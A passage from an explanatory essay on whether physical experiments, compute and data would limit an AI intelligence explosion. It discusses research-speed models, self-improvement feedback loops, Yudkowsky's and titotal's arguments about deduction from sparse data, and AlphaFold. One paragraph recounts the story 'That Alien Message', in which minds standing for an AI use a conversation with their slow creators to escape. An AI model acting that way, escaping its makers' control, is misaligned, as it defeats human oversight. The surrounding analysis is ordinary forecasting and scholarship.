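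In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones identifies human judgment as the weak link in science. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which hypothesis to test. A seed AI might make those decisions itself, and experiments would then become the weak link.

More money can speed up some research tasks but not others. Benjamin Jones calculates that if machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, research goes 2.25 times as fast when ρ is −1. Charles Jones's formula gives 1.5 for the same share. Benjamin Jones's figure is higher because he lets the laboratory spend the third it has saved on the remaining tasks. The drug team could buy more incubators with that money, but its cells would age no faster, so 1.5 is the better guide for a project limited by latency.

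### Luuk's model of choosing tests

So far, better thinking has meant faster thinking or more of it. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models the effect of choosing experiments more wisely. In the model, choosing takes no time, and every experiment takes the same time whoever chose it.

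A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive, meaning that testing them would lead to progress. Intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that a test is productive is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

The advantage M of a cleverer mind over an ordinary one is the ratio of their chances of success on each test. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, a mind with β at 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and one with β at 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. M is therefore 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. On average, the ordinary mind needs about 5.3 tests for each success and the cleverer one about 1.1.

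If every hypothesis is productive, both minds always succeed and M is 1. As productive hypotheses become rarer, random picks stop helping, and M approaches the ratio of the two values of β, which is 9 in this example. Luuk calls this ratio a ceiling that holds however difficult the task is.

He then simulated the search. Each run had 100 real hypotheses, and in the main settings another 900 that could never lead to progress. The value of a real hypothesis depended on which others the agent had already accepted, and the agent could test some only after confirming others. The agent began with a tenth of the real hypotheses confirmed. A test took one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. Luuk ran each setting 100 times at each of five intelligence levels and recorded how long the agent took to make all the progress it could.

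| Agent | β | Digital setting | Physical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly random | 0.0009 | 814 | 80,626 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 90 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent | 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect | 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

Even the perfect chooser needs 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Dividing by the time per test gives about nine tests in both settings. The ordinary agent makes about 88 tests in the physical setting, most of them wasted. Greater intelligence can eliminate the wasted tests, but it can't reduce the total below about nine.

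Luuk argues that this poses a dilemma for anyone who expects very rapid discovery. In an easier setting with no useless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. When he made three-quarters of the hypotheses useless, it was 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary agent had become much slower. The superintelligent agent's own time hardly changed, from 12 units to 13. Intelligence therefore gives a large speed advantage only where the search is hard. In the physical world, hard searches usually need slow tests, so a large advantage need not mean quick results.

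He is right that we can't work out dates from a multiple, but we can't work them out from the floor of 902 units either unless we know how long a unit is. If a physical test takes a day, nine tests take nine days. If it takes ten weeks, as in the drug project, they take about 21 months. The multiple is what matters for comparing an AI with human science, and the superintelligent agent finished the physical search about nine times as fast as the ordinary one.

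### How far to trust the model

The ceiling follows from the β values Luuk chose for the two minds. If the ordinary researcher's β is 0.1, no agent can be more than ten times as fast. Luuk also tried 0.009, which raises the superintelligent agent's ceiling to 100 and its measured advantage to 55. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, and it probably varies from problem to problem, although the ceiling assumes it doesn't. If a harder problem cut the ordinary researcher's β from 0.1 to 0.01 and left the AI's at 0.9, the ceiling would rise from 9 to 90.

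Luuk assumes that the time per test is fixed, and calls this "the model's strongest structural commitment". He argues that a quicker method would itself need testing at the old pace. That is true of the method's first use, but he concedes that later tests could be much faster and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

Each test in the simulation also settles only one hypothesis, so nine steps forward need at least nine tests. If each experiment settled three useful hypotheses, three experiments could be enough. Luuk thinks richer experiments would make little difference because the perfect chooser already runs close to the fewest tests possible, but that minimum applies only when every step needs its own test.

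He also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, arguing that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. He cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But a sound prediction can be useful long before it is confirmed, because researchers can use it to decide which other tests to skip.

According to the appendix, the simulated agent runs one test at a time and records the result before it picks another hypothesis. Luuk addresses parallel testing only in words, saying that it raises throughput but often cannot shorten the decisive tests or those that depend on earlier results. That is a fair point, but parallel testing would still change his numbers. With ten laboratories, the ordinary agent's 88 tests might fit into as few as nine rounds, about as long as the perfect chooser takes with one laboratory. The perfect chooser could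 gain too, wherever its nine tests didn't depend on one another. Parallel testing would therefore shorten the search and make good judgment less of an advantage.

Despite these faults, the model supplies something missing from Amdahl's law, which is the possibility of needing fewer tests. Combining the two means dividing the experimental share of a project by M:

S = 1 / ((1 − p)/M + p/s)

With p at 0.8, s at 1,000 and M at 4.8, the speed-up is about 23, compared with 5 when the AI only thinks faster. This assumes the tests run one after another. A laboratory that already tests forty drugs at once would gain less, because its wasted tests cost money but add very little calendar time.

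## Does an AI need physical experiments to improve itself?

The drug team has to wait for living cells, but an AI that improves its own software can test its ideas with software experiments. Suppose a researcher thinks showing a model its training data in a different order would help it learn. She trains two small models, one with the new order and one without, and compares their scores. The test may take an hour or a week. If the change helps, she repeats the test with larger models, since some ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one. Ideas that still work go into the next full training run.

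None of this needs a laboratory, but it does need chips, data and time, which are all scarce. Every test occupies chips that another test could have used, every model needs data to learn from, and a full training run takes months. Most of the computing power goes into the tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments and similar work. Experiments could therefore be a bottleneck even in AI research, because chips and training time are limited.

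### Three feedback loops

AI can improve through better hardware as well as better software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories and mine the raw materials.

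| Loop | Main wait | Where physical work enters | Chance of accelerating alone | Room to multiply effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | Only in running existing chips | About 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | Hardware experiments and chip manufacture | About 65% | 10<sup>6</sup> |
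| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Mining, transport, construction and manufacture | About 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>, using energy captured on Earth |

The percentages are the three writers' very rough odds that progress would keep accelerating if nothing like regulation or war interrupted it. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, and the last column shows how far each loop could raise it before reaching physical limits. The software figure, twelve factors of ten, is especially uncertain. People learn using roughly 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and the writers suppose that the first AI to match top humans might need 10<sup>29</sup>, so catching up with people accounts for about five of the twelve. The other seven are a guess about how far software could surpass the brain.

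Physical experiments become necessary in the chip technology loop. The writers call this loop "virtual" only because they define it as research and design work, and they acknowledge that researchers have to carry out hardware experiments in the physical world. Some of that work is very slow. Ord says that designing a successor to the ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

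The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is also the most likely to keep accelerating, because doubling the number of robots and factories doubles their output. If the software loop stalled, AI could still improve through better and more plentiful chips, but its pace would then depend on physical experiments and construction. A sudden intelligence explosion would therefore have to come from software. In the most gradual scenario judged plausible, progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and takes off later.

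### Would each improvement arrive faster than the last?

A better AI does better research, but research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects using a single number, r, the returns to research effort. If doubling the research effort doubles the quality of AI software, r is 1. If it quadruples the quality, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, because halving the computation a model needs lets twice as many copies run on the same chips. Each doubling of quality therefore takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

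Ho and Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues convert these estimates into a speed by modelling the growth rate of software quality A as proportional to A<sup>λ − β</sup>. Here r = λ/β, where λ is again the exponent for the number of researchers and β (unrelated to the β in Luuk's model) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

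λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of quality makes progress 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace for training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

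The 17 months begin only when AI does all AI research, and the calculation leaves out any limits from compute or data. Even without those limits, the result is uncertain, because the 90% intervals for the three areas together span about 0.4 to 3.2, and only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill are themselves wary of using r this way. They estimate that an AI company spends about two-thirds of its research budget on compute. In a software explosion, the number of researchers grows while the number of chips stays the same. Even if ρ is 0 in the CES formula, where there is no fixed cap, the effective r is only a third of the measured one, or between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would still fade.

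### Can more thinking make up for a shortage of chips?

A good researcher can get by with less compute by choosing better tests or running them on smaller models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee if it can easily replace researchers, but the ratio should have changed much less if each input is of little use without the other. The size of the response gives σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

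Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, which counts raw compute, gives a σ of 2.58. That would make compute and researchers strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent a software explosion as long as r was above 1.

Their alternative estimate counts experiments close in size to the best models of the day. Those models grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies kept moving money from pay to compute while the price of a large experiment rose faster than pay, which suggests that they could not do without large experiments. The resulting σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

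If σ is below 1, a software explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

Both estimates use the same 27 observations, one per company per year, and the data are poor. The headcounts include operations staff, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year which implies that research used nine times as much compute as final training, perhaps because it defines research differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if the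 true ratio stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

It isn't clear which estimate to believe. The baseline rests on better data, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that adjusting for model size should not have changed the answer if raw compute were the right measure. The pessimistic estimate assumes that researchers never get better at using small tests to predict how a large model will behave. If AI researchers learned to make equally good predictions from models a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many useful tests on the same chips.

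Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of past data would add little, and that the best next step is to run experiments on AI research itself. A company could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare what they discover. It could also check how often ideas that work in small models still work in large ones. This is sensible because compute and research staff have grown together for years, which makes their effects hard to separate. But few organisations can afford the training runs needed to test ideas at the largest scale, and Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

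### How much would training runs slow things down?

Even with plenty of chips and data, a new model has to finish training before it can help to design the next one. Full runs of three months are hard to reconcile with the calculation of a tenfold speed-up. By the third doubling, software quality would be doubling in less time than one full run takes. At ten times today's pace, it would double about every two weeks. A three-month run would then span more than six doublings, so each new model would have to be about a hundred times as good as the last by this measure, unless training became much shorter.

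Training could become somewhat shorter. Developers can keep improving an existing model after its main training, and some of these improvements take only days. They can also use a more efficient training method to reach a given level of ability sooner. But if they use the whole gain to shorten the run, the new model will be no more capable than the old one. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far either approach can go.

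Ord doubts that the generation time can shrink toward zero. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as when an AI agent redesigns the software that connects it to its tools. But such loops cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens the generation time, settle into a steep exponential once that time can't fall further, and then level off near some limit.

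For example, if each three-month generation tripled software quality, quality would rise 81-fold in a year, compared with about sixfold at the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

### Would an AI run out of data?

Today's models have learned mainly from human writing and from tasks that people designed. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. He doesn't expect the quantity of data to be the main problem, because better software lets models reach the same ability with less data and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. He is more concerned about data quality and about data on new methods.

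Companies now improve their training data by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once an AI is better than the best people, they can no longer give it better examples to copy, so it will have to produce them itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one or by practising on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

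An AI that matched human researchers on existing methods might fall behind them on new methods it invented, a problem Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". Present-day models understand current methods because their training data contain millions of articles, questions and programs about them. No such material exists for a newly invented method. A human researcher might learn the method from one good paper, but today's AI has low sample efficiency, so it learns much less from the same paper. Developers could have the AI write a large and varied set of examples or improve its sample efficiency, but both would take time and compute.

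Davidson thinks these data problems would not change whether progress accelerates, because they would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step would otherwise take half as long as the one before, that will still be true when every step takes 50% longer. He would be surprised if the problems made the explosion last more than twice as long.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap staying the same. If each new method were further from anything people had written about, the handicap could grow with each step, and the steps might stop getting shorter. Davidson also concedes that compute could block an explosion even if data does not. Some software improvements help only in larger models. He says the estimates of r should be halved if progress would have been half as fast without growth in training compute. All three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r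 would then fall below 1.

Several sceptics had made a stronger argument about data before Davidson's essay came out. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Some of it is know-how that people have never written down, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and further delays, which together could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says this work depends on scarce human experts and that anyone who rushes it will "just produce slop".

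Reed's TSMC example is about making chips, which the software loop doesn't need. AI companies can study their own researchers at work, so their data problem should be easier than TSMC's. But the sceptics may well be right about the period before an explosion. Even Forethought's essay says that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because developers have plenty of examples of code but far fewer of good judgment about what to try next.

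### How strong is the feedback now?

AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

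Cunningham and colleagues trace the effect of one extra point on the index through the software loop. The point makes research more productive, which makes software more efficient. They assume that these two percentage gains are equal, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Each 1% gain in efficiency then adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, the first point must lead to at least one more, so it must raise research productivity by at least 1/0.065, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that it raises productivity by 9%, so one point leads to about 0.6 of a point, then about a third of a point, and the effect dies away.

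Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Both the 9% and the 15% are uncertain. The 9% is based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, and the self-reported gains that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.4 times in a survey of technical workers to about four times at Anthropic. The 15% depends on how fast software has been improving. They use a tripling each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year that covers more of the development process. If only that figure is changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself.

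However, the threshold may be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold should be higher. Parker Whitfill worked on the estimates of r, the study of compute and the calculation of the threshold, so the three are not independent.

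Two members of the team call the calculation "very loose" in an informal note published by METR (2026). They find no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding agents and compute also adds friction and repeated work. The measurements so far are too rough to show which view is right.

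Progress might also accelerate for a while and then stall. AI helps most with work that a computer can check easily, such as making a program run faster, and some of that work leaves little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, its speed can at most double. For the acceleration to continue after that, AI would have to help with harder parts of the research, such as designing new kinds of model.

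### Would skill in AI research carry over to chemistry or biology?

After a software explosion, an AI could be superhuman at AI research but still mediocre at chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The software loop requires only the narrow ones. Ord likewise doubts that current methods, even with unlimited compute, could master fields that have no clear way to score an answer.

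In Forethought's essay on data, Davidson replies that trained networks transfer badly between fields but learning methods transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning program AlphaZero mastered both games. Engineers designed the type of network behind today's language models to handle text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, but people can use it to learn string theory. On this view, an intelligence explosion would produce a learning method that could learn chemistry from about as much experience as a person needs. Developers could test each candidate method on tasks very different from those used to develop it, including a few physical ones.

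Davidson's examples are more convincing for digital work than for chemistry. AlphaZero could practise as much as it needed because a computer can simulate chess and Go perfectly, which nobody can do for chemical reactions in general. The design developed for text still needed large new collections of data before it could handle images. And human learning evolved in the physical world before people applied it to abstract subjects, whereas an AI would have to start with abstract subjects and then apply what it learned to the physical world.

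Self-driving cars developed along a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, according to work by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited in Transformer, because safety and practical concerns limited how quickly each version could learn. Transformer also notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so a more sample-efficient AI might need far less practice than today's self-driving cars did. But the teenager has already spent more than fifteen years learning how people and objects move.

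Davidson thinks people could quickly gather enough data on most existing jobs. If a thousand people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. He expects some organisations to refuse to share their data, but guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. If the recordings came from chemists, a sample-efficient AI might learn how they plan a synthesis, read their instruments and decide to abandon a failing approach.

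This would bring an AI up to the level of present-day chemists, but the recordings would not contain results of experiments nobody had run. An experienced chemist's sense of which untried reactions are promising also comes partly from recent results, so it goes out of date as the field advances. An AI would have some advantage because every copy could learn from every experiment, while a human chemist sees only a few at first hand. But it would still have to wait for laboratories to produce the results. According to Transformer, both sides of the argument about data mostly accept this. Even a fully general AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

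## How much could be learned from data that already exist?

Scientists have collected an enormous amount of data, and a much better thinker might find answers in it without waiting for new experiments. Kelly thought this would achieve little, because most of the data needed to pick out the right hypothesis don't exist yet. Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view, that people use only a tiny part of what they could learn from their observations.

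### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made his case in *That Alien Message* (2008), which combines a short story with an argument. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 by our standards, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The changes form a string of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive.

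Nobody knows what the bits mean, so people look for patterns. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the string roughly repeats itself every 512 groups, which suggests a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, two explanations remain. The grid may be a flat projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a simple program in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. People can easily invent a theory that fits data they have already seen, so researchers show only the first 32 rows to bright students who have never looked at the grid and check how well their theories predict the other 224.

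Ten years later, a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. A third grid, after another ten years, shows how the movements speed up and slow down, and physicists have to revise their equations. These three grids give them most of the physics of the other universe, so the fourth adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

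The people in the story turn out to stand for an AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens who sent the grids stand for its makers. The aliens talk with the people for three of their days, which the people experience as half a billion years and use to escape. Along the way, the people solve the aliens' version of protein folding in about a century, which is about a twentieth of a second for the aliens.

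Yudkowsky bases his best-known claim on this, that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" but would be under direct consideration. He accepts that a finite amount of data can teach only a finite amount, but he objects when people assume that the limit must be close to what humans achieve.

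The most detailed reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal concedes that an AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that solid objects exist, that they are three-dimensional, and that they accelerate as they fall. But later frames mostly repeat the earlier ones, so frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

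titotal then points out that a video of two falling apples looks like evidence against Newton's theory. Newton held that masses attract each other, but the apples fall side by side and don't visibly approach each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would accelerate toward each other at about 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres per second squared. (titotal gives a figure about ten times too small, but the correction doesn't rescue the AI.) In ten seconds, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre, while a gentle breeze would push it several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

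Many other theories fit the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose that something out of view is about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in the picture. titotal later says that the example pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics projects that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

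The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's argument more than titotal allows. Einstein's work on general relativity began with the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that seriously considered the spaceship might soon start to reason in the same way.

In the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, one reader objects that titotal treats Newton's theory as the default. The reader argues that evidence for a force that weakens with the square of distance fits Einstein's theory just as well, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find the two theories about equally simple. titotal agrees that relativity was the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and light, but says it is not the simplest explanation of three pictures.

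Yudkowsky's claim is plausible if it only means that the AI would think of relativity as one of many possibilities, but that would be much less useful than knowing that relativity is right.

### Mercury's orbit

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a better example, the test of general relativity during the solar eclipse of May 1919. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to photograph stars close to the edge of the eclipsed Sun and found that the Sun bent the starlight by about as much as Einstein had predicted.

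Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit. Even allowing for the pull of the other planets, Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of shift per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) unexplained. Einstein's theory gave the right figure and had no number he could have adjusted to make it fit. Many scientists gave this little weight because the measurements were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call that attitude a "crutch" for a civilisation whose scientists fool themselves with hindsight and sometimes cheat.

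They say that the theory waited eight years for its test, but Einstein finished it only in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. The full history supports their argument better than their own version does. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift in Mercury's orbit from an early draft of the theory and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. So an old measurement favoured the right version of the theory over the wrong one, and Einstein corrected his prediction for starlight without any new observation.

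However, Mercury's orbit alone could not have led anyone to relativity. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who discovered the discrepancy in 1859, thought that an unseen planet near the Sun was pulling on Mercury. This was a sensible guess, because in 1846 he had explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus in the same way, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he told them to look. They searched for the second planet for decades, but it wasn't there. Both times, the discrepancy was compatible with an unseen planet, and only further observation showed that one planet was real and the other was not.

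### What Archimedes lacked

Luuk uses Archimedes to argue that genius can't make up for missing observations. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, yet he didn't discover relativity. On a scale from 0 for prehistoric knowledge to 1,000 for relativity, Luuk would put Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Nobody could go from 150 to 950 in one lifetime. Luuk thinks a superintelligence would face the same limit, and could not have worked out the structure of DNA from what people knew before X-ray crystallography.

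His list of what Archimedes lacked includes algebraic notation, calculus, long records of the planets' positions, and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to find any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. Notation and calculus don't belong on the list, because people invented them by thinking, and an Archimedes who thought a thousand times as fast and never died might have invented them too. But he couldn't have learned the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment by thinking alone.

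The comparison also depends on where an AI starts. It would begin with the whole scientific record of the 2020s, and nobody knows how many further steps that record already supports. By Luuk's numbering, Einstein took the last 50 steps to relativity without running an experiment himself.

### How many bits does an answer take?

We can use information theory to work out when thought is enough. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing among N equally likely hypotheses takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits. Suppose the drug team has found a drug that works and thinks it affects one of eight processes in the cell, all equally likely. The team needs log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits, which three well-chosen yes-or-no tests could supply by cutting the list from eight to four, then two, then one.

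A test with m distinguishable outcomes yields at most log<sub>2</sub> m bits. If the team's stain turns the cells one of four colours, each staining yields at most two bits, so one staining can't settle the choice among eight processes, but two different stains might. *That Alien Message* states the same rule for a single bit, which can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

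Most real tests yield much less than the maximum, because their outcomes aren't equally likely. Luuk cites an estimate that there are about 10<sup>33</sup> drug-like molecules. Choosing one of them takes only about 110 bits. But if a molecule picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of working, testing it yields about 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer will almost certainly be no. A researcher with a good theory can learn more from each test by picking molecules whose outcome is really in doubt.

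Now suppose that two of the eight processes would turn the cells the same colour under every stain the team has used. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under hypothesis A / probability of the data under hypothesis B)

If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. However long the team studies the stained cells, it will need a different measurement to decide between the hypotheses.

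Thinking can still help in such a case. A reasoner can prefer the simpler hypothesis before seeing any data. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that Yudkowsky has in mind, considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and halves its starting weight for each extra bit of program. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits starts out about a thousand times less likely. But a preference for simplicity isn't evidence, and in Mercury's case the simple guess of one more planet was wrong. A reasoner can also do a calculation nobody has done before and discover that two hypotheses disagree about existing data after all. Einstein did this with Mercury, and a much better thinker could gain most from old data in this way.

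The same arithmetic applies to the falling apple. One commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* guesses that the equations of relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, while a few pictures can supply megabytes. Another replies that a hypothesis must also explain how the laws lead to what the AI sees, which means describing a camera, a planet and an apple. These "bridge rules" would take far more bits than the laws, so an ideal reasoner might prefer more complicated physics with a simpler description of the camera. The first commenter thinks a megabyte would be enough for the bridge rules as well.

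But even a large number of bits is no use if they don't bear on the question. As titotal notes, a 400-megapixel camera records nothing useful in a dark room with its lens cap on. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are of the order of one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, they amount to about a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam picture might cover a millimetre. So the video contains practically no information about which theory is right, however many bits it has. Records of Mercury's orbit did contain that information, because astronomers had tracked the planet carefully through telescopes for generations.

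### Proteins as a test case

Protein folding has since provided a fairly good test of the disagreement between Kelly and Yudkowsky. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. One of the feats Kelly mocked in 2008 was an AI solving the folding problem in hours.

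In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, entered a blind contest in which teams predict newly measured protein structures that the organisers have held back. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regard around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Most predictions take minutes or hours. By 2022, DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

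AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained the program. The archive's American managers estimate that an average structure costs about $100,000 to measure, so replacing those 170,000 would cost about $17 billion. Training on the results of nearly fifty years of laboratory work took about eleven days. The archive has since grown to more than 240,000 structures.

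Kelly was right that thinking alone would not have been enough. AlphaFold predicted protein shapes by finding regularities in examples that thousands of researchers had produced with X-rays, magnets and electron microscopes, not by working out the shapes from the laws of physics.

But the result is also good evidence for Yudkowsky. AlphaFold predicted structures for over a thousand times as many proteins as people had measured, and it drew on data that had mostly been collected for other reasons. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Comparing a protein with its relatives in other species therefore gives AlphaFold hints about which parts lie close together. It finds those relatives in databases of billions of sequences, and its accuracy drops sharply when it can find fewer than about 30.

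A better learner might also have needed fewer structures. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues built an open copy of AlphaFold, called OpenFold, and trained it on subsets of the data. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, it came close to the accuracy it reached with all of them. The archive already held about 50,000 structures in 2008, so the structures needed to solve the problem may have existed when Kelly wrote his essay. We can't be sure, because the sequence databases were much smaller then. The learning methods and the computers were certainly missing, and an AI that arrived in 2008 with both might have learned more from the existing data than he expected.

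AlphaFold succeeded partly because evolution reuses the same kinds of fold, so a new protein often resembles something in the archive. It does less well where the archive has little relevant data. It usually gives one shape, although many proteins switch between several. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold can mark these as uncertain but can't predict how they move. Its makers also did not design it to predict how a single mutation affects a protein's stability. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA and drug molecules, but it sometimes predicts an orderly structure where none exists.

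Even with a perfect structure, the drug team wouldn't know whether blocking a protein slows ageing. That depends on what the protein does in the rest of the cell and the body, which archives of protein structures don't record.

### When can a simulation replace an experiment?

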